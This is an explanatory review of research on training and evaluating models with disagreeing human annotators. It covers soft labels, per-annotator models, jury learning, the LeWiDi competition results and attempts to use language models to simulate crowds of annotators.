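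Finally, the researchers shuffled the distributions between photographs. Accuracy fell to 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and the loss rose to 2.30, the score of a model that gives all ten labels equal probability. This confirms that the distributions must match the photographs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the information about disagreement. The shuffle also destroyed the correct labels, since a photograph of a cat might receive the votes for a ship. Shuffling only among photographs with the same majority label would show what the disagreement adds.

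### Weaker evidence from text

Results are less consistent for texts with only a few annotators. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained only the last layer of a language model on GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people from a list of 28 emotions. With three standard methods, models trained on label distributions matched the annotators' votes slightly less well than models trained on majority labels. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the votes (where 0 is a perfect match) was 0.528 to 0.538, compared with 0.516 to 0.524 for majority labels.

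The models trained on distributions made predictions that were too spread out. When the researchers sharpened these predictions by moving probability towards the most likely answers, the divergence fell to between 0.470 and 0.482. They don't report the divergence for majority-label models after the same sharpening, so it is unclear which kind of training would then give the lower divergence.

In another emotion study, *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), models trained on yes/no labels had the highest F1, while those trained on vote shares fitted the annotators' uncertainty better. The label for an emotion was "yes" if at least one annotator had chosen it, so a model that correctly learns a vote share of one third may count as wrong because its probability is below one half.

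In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) trained a model to find tweets that leave a premise or conclusion of an argument unstated. F1, averaged over the two classes, rose from 0.647 with majority labels to 0.676 with soft labels. But the test set had only 149 tweets, and the improvement in accuracy amounts to about three more tweets classified correctly. The soft labels came from Dawid and Skene's model, so they aren't vote shares. Pastor and Oostdijk also changed the loss function, and they note that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the disagreement.

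### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) measured the effect separately on contested and unanimous items. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34 per cent. Annotators repeated their earlier answer 93 per cent of the time on 96 comments that appeared twice, while two different annotators agreed on about 77 per cent of all comments. If the repeated comments were typical, most of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators, unlike in the repeat test by Abercrombie and colleagues.

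The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, in three ways: on majority labels, on label distributions, and with one output per annotator. They trained and tested each model on each dialect separately and then on all three together.

Averaged over both models and the three dialects, F1 against the majority label was almost the same for all three methods, at 0.751 to 0.755. The Manhattan distance from the votes was 0.508 with majority labels, 0.486 with distributions and 0.470 with one output per annotator. For a yes/no question, half the distance is the error in the predicted share of votes, so the average errors were about 25, 24 and 23.5 percentage points respectively. Across two models and four test sets, the two new methods had 16 comparisons with majority labels, and only five showed a clear difference in distance. Four were improvements, but AraBERT trained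 on distributions did slightly worse on Egyptian comments. F1 did not clearly change in any of the 16 comparisons.

These averages are small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The table shows how the distance changed when the researchers replaced majority labels with distributions. A negative number means the model came closer to the annotators.

| Model and test comments | All | Contested | Unanimous |
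|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT, Saudi | +0.004 | −0.169 | +0.092 |
| MARBERT, Egyptian | −0.030 | +0.067 | −0.062 |
| MARBERT, Moroccan | −0.048 | −0.122 | −0.011 |
| MARBERT, all dialects | −0.007 | −0.258 | +0.104 |
| AraBERT, Saudi | +0.009 | −0.088 | +0.058 |
| AraBERT, Egyptian | +0.019 | −0.104 | +0.060 |
| AraBERT, Moroccan | +0.007 | −0.133 | +0.077 |
| AraBERT, all dialects | −0.011 | −0.214 | +0.078 |

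The model improved on contested comments in seven of the eight rows and got worse on unanimous ones in six. In the MARBERT row for all dialects, 31 per cent of comments were contested, so a large improvement on them and a smaller decline on the rest almost cancelled out (0.31 × −0.258 + 0.69 × 0.104 ≈ −0.01).

Models with one output per annotator changed less, and in no consistent direction. When trained on a single dialect, they moved further from the annotators on contested Saudi and Egyptian comments. When trained on all dialects, only MARBERT moved clearly closer to the annotators on contested comments.

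### How the average can improve without better knowledge of disagreement

A model can reduce its average distance simply by becoming less certain about everything. Suppose a model trained on majority labels gives every comment a probability of 0 or 1, and a model trained on distributions makes the same decisions but always with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. Take ten comments:

- On five, the annotators split two to one and the model sides with the majority. The error in the share falls from 0.33 to 0.13.
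- On four, the annotators are unanimous and the model agrees with them. The error rises from 0 to 0.2.
- On one, the annotators are unanimous and the model is wrong. The error falls from 1 to 0.8.

The average error falls from 0.27 to 0.23. But the second model is equally uncertain about all ten comments, so its predictions don't show which ones people disagree on. In this simplified case, the average improves whenever the contested comments and the unanimous comments the model gets wrong together outnumber the unanimous comments it gets right. In the Arabic data, about a third of the comments were contested, and the majority-label models were wrong on 9 to 23 per cent of the unanimous ones. The contested and misclassified comments together would therefore be nearly as numerous as the rest, which is consistent with the small changes in the averages.

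Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether the models could recognize contested comments by calculating how often a model was less certain about a random contested comment than about a random unanimous one. Guessing would give 0.5. The Arabic models scored between 0.58 and 0.67, while a simple classifier that only counts words scored 0.59 to 0.60. Training on distributions instead of majority labels improved the score in seven of eight cases, but by at most 0.04.

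The models also marked each comment as contested or not. In 13 of 16 cases, they had a lower F1 score than a rule that marks every comment as contested. In the other three, models trained on label distributions marked too many comments as contested. One marked 56 per cent of the Egyptian comments, although only 25 per cent were contested.

The votes may account for part of this failure, since three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time even if opinion on a comment is evenly divided. Measuring how much of the failure is due to the models would require more annotators per comment.

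### GPT-5.6 Terra on the same comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga gave the same test to GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without training it on the data. The prompts contained the annotators' definition of sexism and some labelled examples. One prompt asked whether the comment was sexist, and another asked how many of the three annotators would say yes. The table compares the model's results with AraBERT's for all dialects combined. The last column gives scores on the test of uncertainty about contested comments, where 0.5 is chance.

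| Model | F1 | Distance | Recognizing contested comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 0.702 | – | 0.600 |
| AraBERT, majority labels | 0.771 | 0.476 | 0.615 |
| AraBERT, distributions | 0.776 | 0.453 | 0.647 |
| AraBERT, one output per annotator | 0.777 | 0.445 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, yes or no | 0.799 | 0.467 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, number of annotators | 0.809 | 0.398 | 0.601 |

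When asked for the number of annotators, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the votes on average, but it recognized contested comments no better than the word-counting classifier. For single dialects, the researchers also showed it eight of a particular annotator's labels and asked it to judge as that person would. This prompt led to fewer errors about individual annotators than the yes/no prompt for the Saudi and Egyptian comments, but more for the Moroccan ones, where the error rate rose from 20.6 to 23.7 per cent.

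GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained models also made different kinds of mistakes. Between 71 and 86 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were comments it wrongly labelled sexist, while the trained models wrongly labelled comments sexist about as often as they missed sexist ones. When only one of the three annotators labelled a comment sexist, GPT-5.6 Terra usually did too. Among the Moroccan annotators, it agreed 83 to 85 per cent of the time with the two who used the sexist label most, and 73 per cent with the third.

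One researcher sorted 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly called sexist and both trained models got right. Thirty-five gave religious advice or rules about modesty, such as one telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 as not sexist. The trained models instead missed sexist comments without open insults, such as one saying that a wife's duty is obedience and raising the children. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged even more comments when given a broader definition that did not mention women, so the wording of the prompt explains only part of the problem.

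Four smaller language models built for Arabic had lower F1 than the trained models. Asking them for the number of annotators lowered their F1 further in 15 of 16 cases. One model answered "3" for almost every comment, and another gave numbers above 3 for 958 of 1,347 comments. The same question brought their answers closer to the votes on contested comments in 15 of 16 cases, but moved them further from the votes on unanimous comments, also in 15 of 16. Changing only the question therefore produced the same trade-off as soft-label training.

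GPT-5.6 Terra and the four smaller models all had their lowest F1 on Egyptian comments. The proportion of sexist comments, the proportion of contested comments and the comments' distance from standard Arabic each explained little of the gap. Because different people judged each dialect, the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the comments, the models' command of Egyptian Arabic or the Egyptian annotators' standards.

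### Why the gains on photographs look larger

The drop in cross-entropy loss from 0.73 to 0.51 on CIFAR-10H can't be compared directly with the drop in Manhattan distance from 0.508 to 0.486 on the Arabic comments, because the two measures penalize overconfidence differently. If every annotator chose the same answer and further training raises the model's probability for it from 0.01 to 0.1, the cross-entropy halves from 4.6 to 2.3, while the Manhattan distance falls only from 1.98 to 1.8. Soft-label training mainly makes confident mistakes less confident, so its benefit shows most clearly in a measure based on logarithms.

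Having only three votes per comment also keeps the distance high. Even a perfect prediction of a 60–40 split would be 0.46 away, on average, from the split among three votes.

Fewer training judgements can't be the whole explanation. With five simulated judgements per photograph, soft-label training on CIFAR-10H still had a loss of 0.59, compared with 0.73 for majority labels based on all 51. In Kohli's experiment on ChaosNLI, a few judgements per pair brought most of the improvement in KL divergence but much less of the improvement in entropy correlation. A small group of annotators may therefore be enough to make a model's predictions suitably cautious, but is much less useful for training it to predict where people disagree.

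## Tests of models that predict each annotator

An annotator-level model predicts how a particular annotator, such as A813, would judge an item. Its predictions for a group can be combined into a label distribution, so researchers can compare it with models trained on vote shares. It also lets developers decide whose predicted judgements should count.

### One output per annotator

The obvious way to predict each annotator's judgements is to train a separate model for each annotator. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compared this with a design that needs less computation. All the annotators share one language model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and each annotator has a small output layer that uses those numbers to predict that person's judgement. Every judgement trains both the annotator's own layer and the shared model, so predictions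 for a person who judged few items still benefit from everyone else's judgements.

Researchers tested two designs, a shared network with one output per annotator and a set of separate models, one per annotator. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had judged for hate speech, with about three judging each post. The researchers predicted the majority label by taking a vote among all 18 outputs, including those for annotators who had not judged the post. The shared network had an F1 of 0.595, compared with 0.573 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels and 0.535 for the 18 separate models. Training took 22 minutes for the shared network, 21 minutes for the ordinary model and 158 minutes for the separate models.

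The shared network and the ordinary model gave different answers on 1,945 posts, and the shared network was right on about two-thirds of them. Most of these were harmless posts that the ordinary model had flagged, often because they contained a slur or the name of a social group. The ordinary model caught 69 per cent of the hateful posts, compared with 60 per cent for the shared network, so giving it a stricter cutoff might have closed part of the gap.

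The shared network predicted individual judgements with an F1 of 0.632. The researchers did not score the ordinary model on the same judgements, so this figure doesn't show how much distinguishing between annotators improved the predictions.

The design needs many labels from each annotator. The Gab annotators had judged about 4,800 posts each on average. In GoEmotions, the Reddit dataset, some of the 82 annotators had judged fewer than 100 comments, and some had never used a particular emotion label, so the model's outputs for them had no examples of that emotion to learn from. The shared network scored higher than the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. With only the 53 most active annotators, it scored higher on four, but the two models' scores still largely overlapped.

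Disagreement among the outputs predicted disagreement among people better than the ordinary model's uncertainty did. But a model trained directly to predict the amount of disagreement on each Gab post did about as well, so predicting where people disagree doesn't require a model of each person.

### Learned annotator vectors and DisCo

A separate layer for each person becomes unwieldy with thousands of annotators. Xu and Jurgens describe an alternative in which each annotator has only a vector, a short list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. One shared network combines the annotator's vector with the vector for the text.

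In a toy version, the first number in a comment's vector stands for swearing and the second for insults to a group. The model multiplies matching numbers, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

- comment: (0.8, 0.3)
- annotator P: (−1, 3), total −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1, probability of "offensive" 0.52
- annotator Q: (2, 1), total 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9, probability of "offensive" 0.87

Annotator Q objects to swearing, and annotator P objects to insults to groups. Real annotator vectors have dozens of numbers or more, and these numbers usually have no such plain meaning. Annotators who judge alike can have similar vectors, so the model can use what it has learned about one person to predict another's judgments.

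DisCo, short for Distribution from Context, predicts both individual judgements and the label distribution for an item. Models of this kind have a training loss with two parts:

loss = error on individual judgements + λ × distance between predicted and recorded distributions

The number λ sets how much the second part counts. Without that part, a model could do fairly well on individuals and still get the overall split wrong. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) reports that DisCo could predict different labels for the same text, but that it, too, had trouble when each annotator had judged few items. On one dataset with three possible labels, DisCo confidently learned a single label for over 75 per cent of texts and several labels for only about 12 per cent.

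Another way to handle sparse data is to model groups of annotators who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) sorts annotators into these groups and gives each group one output. Its group models perform better than majority-label models and models of each individual, and they take fewer resources to train than one model per annotator.

A simpler method is to give a large language model some of an annotator's past judgements in the prompt, add a new item and ask the model to predict that person's answer. Bazaid and Zubiaga did this with eight judgements per person in their study of Arabic comments, with mixed results. The two most successful entries in the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement were also based on this method.

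### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses annotator vectors to let a person decide whose judgements should settle a case. In its dataset, 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The user specifies who should fill each seat on a jury, normally of 12, such as a Black woman or a conservative. For each seat, the software randomly picks a matching annotator from the dataset and predicts how that person would rate a new comment. It then averages the jury's predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median of their averages as the verdict.

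In an invented example, a user reserves two of four seats for parents and the other two for people without children. An average of 1 or more counts as toxic.

| Draw | Predicted ratings, parents | Predicted ratings, others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6 and 1.2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Second | 1.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 1.05 |
| Third | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.90 |

The median is 0.95, so the verdict is "not toxic", although one of the three juries would have called the comment toxic. The parents' predicted ratings average 1.33 and the non-parents' average 0.6. With three seats for parents and one for a non-parent, the expected average would be (3 × 1.33 + 0.6) / 4 = 1.15, and the comment would count as toxic. The software can search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that reverses a verdict, which shows users how much the verdict depends on their choice of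 jury.

On new comments, the jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary model that gave one rating per comment was off by 0.90, and a version of the jury learning model given each annotator's groups but not their identity was off by 0.81. The ordinary model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, against 0.87 for White annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

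The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. The moderators gave people who are not White roughly nine of the 12 seats, or 2.9 times their share of the dataset, and gave non-binary people 31.5 times their share. Most moderators said they wanted diverse or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to the groups that the sample comments attacked.

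On average, these juries reversed 13.6 per cent of the ordinary model's decisions. Two random annotators disagreed 46 per cent of the time on the comments whose decisions were reversed, compared with 37 per cent on the rest. Some reversals may have resulted from the juries' more accurate prediction method rather than from the moderators' choice of jurors. Comparing these juries with a simulated jury that had the same mix of people as the dataset would show how many were due to the choice of jurors.

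Nobody on such a jury actually votes or hears the others' arguments. Gordon and colleagues also point out that a user could choose prejudiced jurors, or a company could blame the jury for a decision that is the company's responsibility. They suggest that companies publish the make-up of their juries.

### The LeWiDi competition

Most annotator-level models are tested on different datasets and scored differently, which makes them hard to compare. The best common test is LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements), a competition first held in 2021. The first edition combined six datasets of text and images. More than 100 teams downloaded them but few submitted results, perhaps because the baselines were hard to beat. The 2023 edition used only subjective text tasks, such as detecting misogyny and hate speech, and drew entries from 30 teams. In 2025, Leonardelli and colleagues added a second task,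 so teams could predict each annotator's answers as well as the label distribution for each item.

| Dataset | Possible answers | Annotators | Training judgements per annotator | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in nine languages | yes or no | 506 | 120 | 3,756 |
| Sarcasm in replies to "Steve" | 1 to 6 | 872 | 29 | 704 |
| Paraphrases | −5 to 5 | 4 | 400 | 50 |
| Inference (VariErr) | one or more of three labels | 4 | 361 | 50 |

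The organizers count 15 teams, although their main leaderboard lists 13 teams and two baselines. One baseline guessed at random, and the other always gave the most frequent answer in the training data or, for label distributions, the most frequent distribution. Six teams entered both tasks on all four datasets.

The next table shows the errors that the three teams with the best overall results made in predicting individual annotators' answers. For irony and inference, the figure is the share of predictions that were wrong, counting each of the three inference labels as a separate yes/no prediction. For the two scales, it is the average error as a share of the scale's range.

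| Dataset | Most frequent answer | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 31.6% | 28.9% | 30.0% | 31.9% |
| Sarcasm | 23.9% | 15.6% | 17.2% | 22.8% |
| Paraphrases | 36.2% | 11.9% | 13.4% | 8.0% |
| Inference | 34.5% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 12.4% |

Opt-ICL won both tasks overall. On irony, it was the only system that clearly beat the baseline of always predicting the most frequent answer when predicting individuals' answers, by less than three percentage points. DeMeVa's lead over the baseline was not statistically significant, and twinhter ranked below it. The sarcasm and paraphrase scales left more room for improvement, partly because a model can learn people's habits in using a scale.

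The results for label distributions were similar. The errors in this table are Manhattan distances for irony and inference, and Wasserstein distances for the two scales, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Most frequent distribution | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 |
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Paraphrases | 3.231 | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 |
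| Inference | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 |

For irony, an error of 0.422 means the predicted share of "yes" answers was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. All three teams first predicted each annotator's answers, then combined the predictions into distributions.

### How the winning system worked

Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, first trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary or are uncertain. They then trained it on the competition data, with each training text made up of one annotator's judgements. The model had to predict each judgement from the ones before it, and this trained it to infer a person's habits from examples.

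To predict a new judgement, they filled the prompt with the annotator's demographic details and as many of the annotator's past judgements as would fit, which was about 16 for irony and 29 to 35 for the other datasets. They then read off the model's probability for each permitted answer.

For yes/no questions they submitted the more probable answer, and for scales the median. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.3 to ratings 1 to 4. Guessing 1, the most probable rating, would be off by 1.35 points on average (0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.3 × 3), while guessing the median, 2, would be off by 1.15. To predict the label distribution, they averaged the probabilities over the people who had judged the item. On two datasets they also mixed in the single-answer predictions.

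The method is slow because the prompts are long. Predicting the irony test set took 23.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor, though the researchers had not optimized the method for speed.

### Where smaller models won

The twinhter team trained a much smaller model based on BERT, pairing every text with information about one annotator. The model had the lowest error in predicting individual annotators on the paraphrase and inference tasks, where the four annotators had each supplied hundreds of training judgements, but it did little better than the baseline on sarcasm.

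Twinhter's inference error of 12.4 per cent is so far below the others that it matters how the system used explanations. The paraphrase and inference datasets both include annotators' reasons. A reason given for an earlier item can show a person's habits, but one written for the test item may nearly give away the answer. For example, an annotator who writes that "Q1 asks about everyday heroes and heroines" and Q2 about life under Nazi rule is plainly explaining a low paraphrase rating. The organizers' description of twinhter doesn't specify which explanations it received. The results are also less certain than those for irony and sarcasm because each dataset has only 50 test items.

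Two teams did well by specializing in label distributions for one dataset each. PromotionGo added reworded and translated copies to the irony data, then trained a multilingual model on it with a loss that matched the competition's distance measure. Its error of 0.428 tied with Opt-ICL's. Uncertain Mis(Takes) had a language model write 128 explanations for each inference item and grouped those with similar meanings. The spread of explanations across the groups helped a smaller model estimate the annotators' votes. The team tied with twinhter for first place.

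A team that extended DisCo did worse than the most-frequent-answer baseline in both tasks, on every dataset it entered. A shortage of judgements per annotator can't be the only reason, because the team's errors were also high on the paraphrase dataset, where each annotator had 400 training judgements.

### What the systems learned from

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows the errors in predicting individuals.

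| Version | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrases | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 28.9% | 15.6% | 11.9% | 27.0% |
| No demographic details | 29.5% | 15.6% | 12.2% | 26.8% |
| Only one past judgement in the prompt | 30.5% | 18.5% | 21.6% | 32.1% |
| No training on the competition data | 31.6% | 19.1% | 12.3% | 25.7% |

Past judgements mattered most on the two small datasets. When the prompt included only one past judgement, the error on paraphrases nearly doubled, even though the prompt gave the annotator's identifier and the model had been trained on that person's judgements. On the larger datasets, training on the competition data mattered at least as much as past judgements. Without that training, the system did no better on irony than always predicting the most frequent answer.

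The runner-up, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave GPT-4o ten past judgements from each annotator without training it. One paraphrase annotator often answered 0 for unrelated questions, where the others gave negative ratings. The models tested imitated this habit and never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely gave that answer. Copying a habit like this improves the score, but it reflects how someone uses the scale more than how they understand the questions.

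The same models often predicted that annotators would all give the same answer for texts that looked straightforward but were not. In one irony item, someone recalls a time when a person could live for a day on a few small Indian coins, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found this ironic.

Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that explanations consistently helped on the two datasets that had them. In the DeMeVa team's tests, adding explanations to the past judgements reduced GPT-4o's error in predicting individual annotators on both datasets. But it raised Llama 3.1's error on the inference dataset from 22 to 25 per cent when the examples were chosen to reflect each annotator's usual mix of labels. Without explanations, Llama 3.1 did slightly better than the GPT-4o version the team submitted. Sorensen and Choi also included explanations, but did not test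 their system without them.

Demographic details made a clear difference to Opt-ICL only on irony, where the difference was small. Some teams with smaller models found them more useful. The McMaster team reported gains for RoBERTa, especially from nationality and ethnicity, although the team's final system did not clearly beat the baseline for predicting individual annotators on irony. The twinhter team found annotator details most useful on the datasets with few annotators. With only four annotators, though, a combination of age, gender, nationality and education may simply identify the person.

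### Does background add anything?

A control can show whether a model learns from the content of demographic details or only uses them to tell people apart. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) took the design with one output per annotator and added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. They also trained versions with people assigned to groups at random. If real group differences helped, the models with real groups should perform better than those with random groups.

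"The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation" tested whether information about annotators' demographic groups helps a model predict their individual judgements. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a person resembles the average of their group. The study used 5,002 annotators from the toxicity data behind jury learning, with about 22 judgements each. F1 for women's judgements was 0.622 without group information, 0.623 with the annotators' real groups and 0.624 with randomly assigned groups. The differences were not statistically significant for any group.

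This doesn't contradict the jury learning result, in which adding annotators' groups reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81. The baseline there had no information about the annotators, whereas Orlikowski and his co-authors added groups to a model that already used information about each individual.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 on five tasks, including politeness, offensiveness and the safety judgements in DICES-350. It compared versions of the model given only the text with versions also given four demographic details about the annotator, an identifier for the annotator, or both. On new texts labelled by annotators seen in training, the demographic details improved predictions, the identifier improved them much more, and adding the details to the identifier made no substantial difference.

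The researchers then separated annotators whose combination of details was unique from those whose combination was common. The gains came mainly from annotators with unique combinations. For the others, whose details could not identify them, the researchers found no consistent or substantial gain. This suggests that the model was recognizing individuals rather than learning how people of a certain age or education judge texts. Identifying individuals also improved predictions of label distributions, mostly for texts on which people disagreed.

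In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result. Their model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts. For each judgement, it selects two or three experts based on the text, a vector for the annotator and vectors for the annotator's demographic details, then combines the experts' predictions. This allows different experts to specialize in different kinds of annotator.

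DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group on the toxicity data and for most groups on offensive comments and doctors' conversations with patients. On DICES-350, where annotators' backgrounds predicted their ratings only weakly, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. DEM-MoE's advantage on the other datasets may come from the demographic details, the mixture-of-experts design or both. The main comparison can't show which, because it changes the whole design at once and has no version with shuffled demographic groups. Xu and Jurgens, who also worked on the DEM-MoE study, call the evidence on demographic details mixed.

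Annotators' backgrounds and past judgements may not help much in predicting their labels when they disagree because the question is hard. For example, it can be hard to tell how two neighbouring passages relate when no word such as "because" or "but" connects them. "Ana left early. Ben arrived late" could describe a contrast, a cause or just two events. In the data used in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, annotators gave an average of 6.3 different labels per item at the finest level of detail, more variation than in the other datasets the study compared. This variation probably comes more from the difficulty of the task than from the annotators' outlooks. If people waver among several plausible labels, it is more realistic for a model to predict the label distribution than each person's answer.

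### Annotators the model has never seen

Every annotator in the LeWiDi test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition measured how well systems predict new judgements by the same people. Opt-ICL's label distributions also relied on a record of who had judged each item. A company that wants to predict its users' reactions usually has neither past judgements from those users nor such a record.

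In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues repeated their experiment with no annotators in common between the training and test data, though the same texts could appear in both. Identifiers could not help, because those of the test annotators were absent from the training data. Demographic details improved predictions only negligibly over the text alone. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Deng and others, in which models with learned annotator vectors did no better on new annotators than a model given only the text.

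The toxicity test of DEM-MoE is a partial exception, because only 40 per cent of annotators appeared in both the training and test data. The model's good result may mean that information about annotators' backgrounds helps somewhat in predicting how new annotators will label. However, the scores combine known and new annotators, so they don't show how well the model predicted the new ones.

Past judgements are a more promising way to predict how new annotators will judge, because a prompt can include these examples without further training. Opt-ICL's results on irony and sarcasm give some reason for optimism, because Sorensen and Choi had accidentally left the annotator identifiers out of those prompts and the model had to rely largely on the examples. But its training data included judgements by the same people, and it may have memorised some of them. A proper test would exclude a group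 of annotators from training, then give the model 20 or 30 of each person's judgements and have it predict the rest.

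## Tests of language models as substitutes for a crowd

Past judgements help a model only if someone has collected them, and there may be none for a new question or a group that nobody has surveyed. Developers train general language models on huge amounts of text in which people argue, joke and give opinions, so these models might be able to estimate how a hundred annotators would split on a question without anyone having to recruit them.

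### Four ways to get a distribution

Suppose a team wants to know what share of people would call a comment offensive. It can get a figure from a language model in four main ways:

- **Token probabilities.** Before writing each token (a word or part of one), a model calculates a probability for every possible token. The team asks for A ("offensive") or B ("not offensive") and reads off the probabilities of the two letters.
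- **Repeated sampling.** The team asks the same question 40 times and counts the answers.
- **Stated percentages.** The team asks what percentage of annotators would choose each answer.
- **Role-play.** The team describes a different person in each prompt, asks for that person's answer and adds up the results.

The first two are closely related because, when the model answers with a single letter, repeated sampling only estimates the token probabilities. The result also depends on the temperature, T, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.99 and 0.01.

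Token probabilities show how likely the model is to give each answer, while a percentage stated in its output is an estimate of how many people would give that answer. A model can give "offensive" a probability of 0.99 and still write that 60 per cent of annotators would agree, just as a person can be sure of an opinion and know that many others reject it.

Different methods of getting a distribution from a model can disagree even when the prompt contains the right distribution. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models a biased coin's probability of heads and asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from the stated probabilities. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips or gave the percentages.

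The researchers then compared the methods on American and international opinion surveys and on a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. The models estimated the answers of particular groups, such as Democrats or women. The table shows how many of every 100 estimated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

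| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.6 | 32.5 | – |
| GPT-4 | 22.9 | 27.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24.4 | 32.8 | 49.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25.4 | 30.9 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 45.5 |

Giving every answer an equal share would have been off by 36.3, which is less than the error from the token probabilities. Flattening the probabilities with a higher temperature cut GPT-4's error to 27.3, which suggests that the error came mainly from overconfidence, but it barely helped Llama 3. The gap between the first two columns is partly sampling noise, because 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 11.5 on average.

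Meister and colleagues also had people guess how the groups would answer the American questions. The guesses were off by 25.0, compared with 20.4 for GPT-4's percentages. The researchers are not reassured by GPT-4's smaller error, because people are poor at predicting their political opponents' views and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

### Imitating different people

Simulating a crowd through role-play can produce stereotypes. When asked how likely they were to read a book, models playing Democrats chose "very likely" 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12 per cent for real Democrats. They chose "very unlikely" 13 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for real Democrats. The gap shrank considerably when the prompt included the group's real answer distributions for five similar questions. This method requires an earlier survey of the group, much as predictions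 of individuals are better when they draw on those people's past judgements.

Role-play can also produce too little variety. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers prompted models to imitate particular experts, using the experts' writing and doctoral dissertations. The predictions hardly changed with the expert being imitated. They varied much more between models from different companies, so the researchers used six models from six companies instead.

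In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of pooling on natural language inference. They gave models the exact instructions given to human annotators and treated each response as one participant. They varied the generation settings, the size of models within a family, or the models themselves. Groups of different models could produce label distributions similar to human ones, but they also made idiosyncratic judgements, and their patterns of disagreement differed from people's. The models' explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models can help generate diverse annotations but are not "drop-in replacements" for annotators.

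### Why training for one best answer narrows the output

A language model first learns to predict the next token in text. As with repeated labelling, if 60 per cent of similar passages continue with A and 40 per cent with B, the model learns to give A a probability of 0.6. Developers then train it further to be a useful assistant, often by rewarding good answers.

Suppose the model earns one point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person, and it answers A with probability q:

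average reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards answering A every time. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Concentrating probability on one answer does no harm in arithmetic, where only one answer is correct, but it removes the minority's answers to opinion questions.

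*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training models to reason makes this worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes a long chain of reasoning and earns a reward if a program confirms the final answer, usually to a mathematics or coding problem. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models derived from it with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The tasks were to judge hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies.

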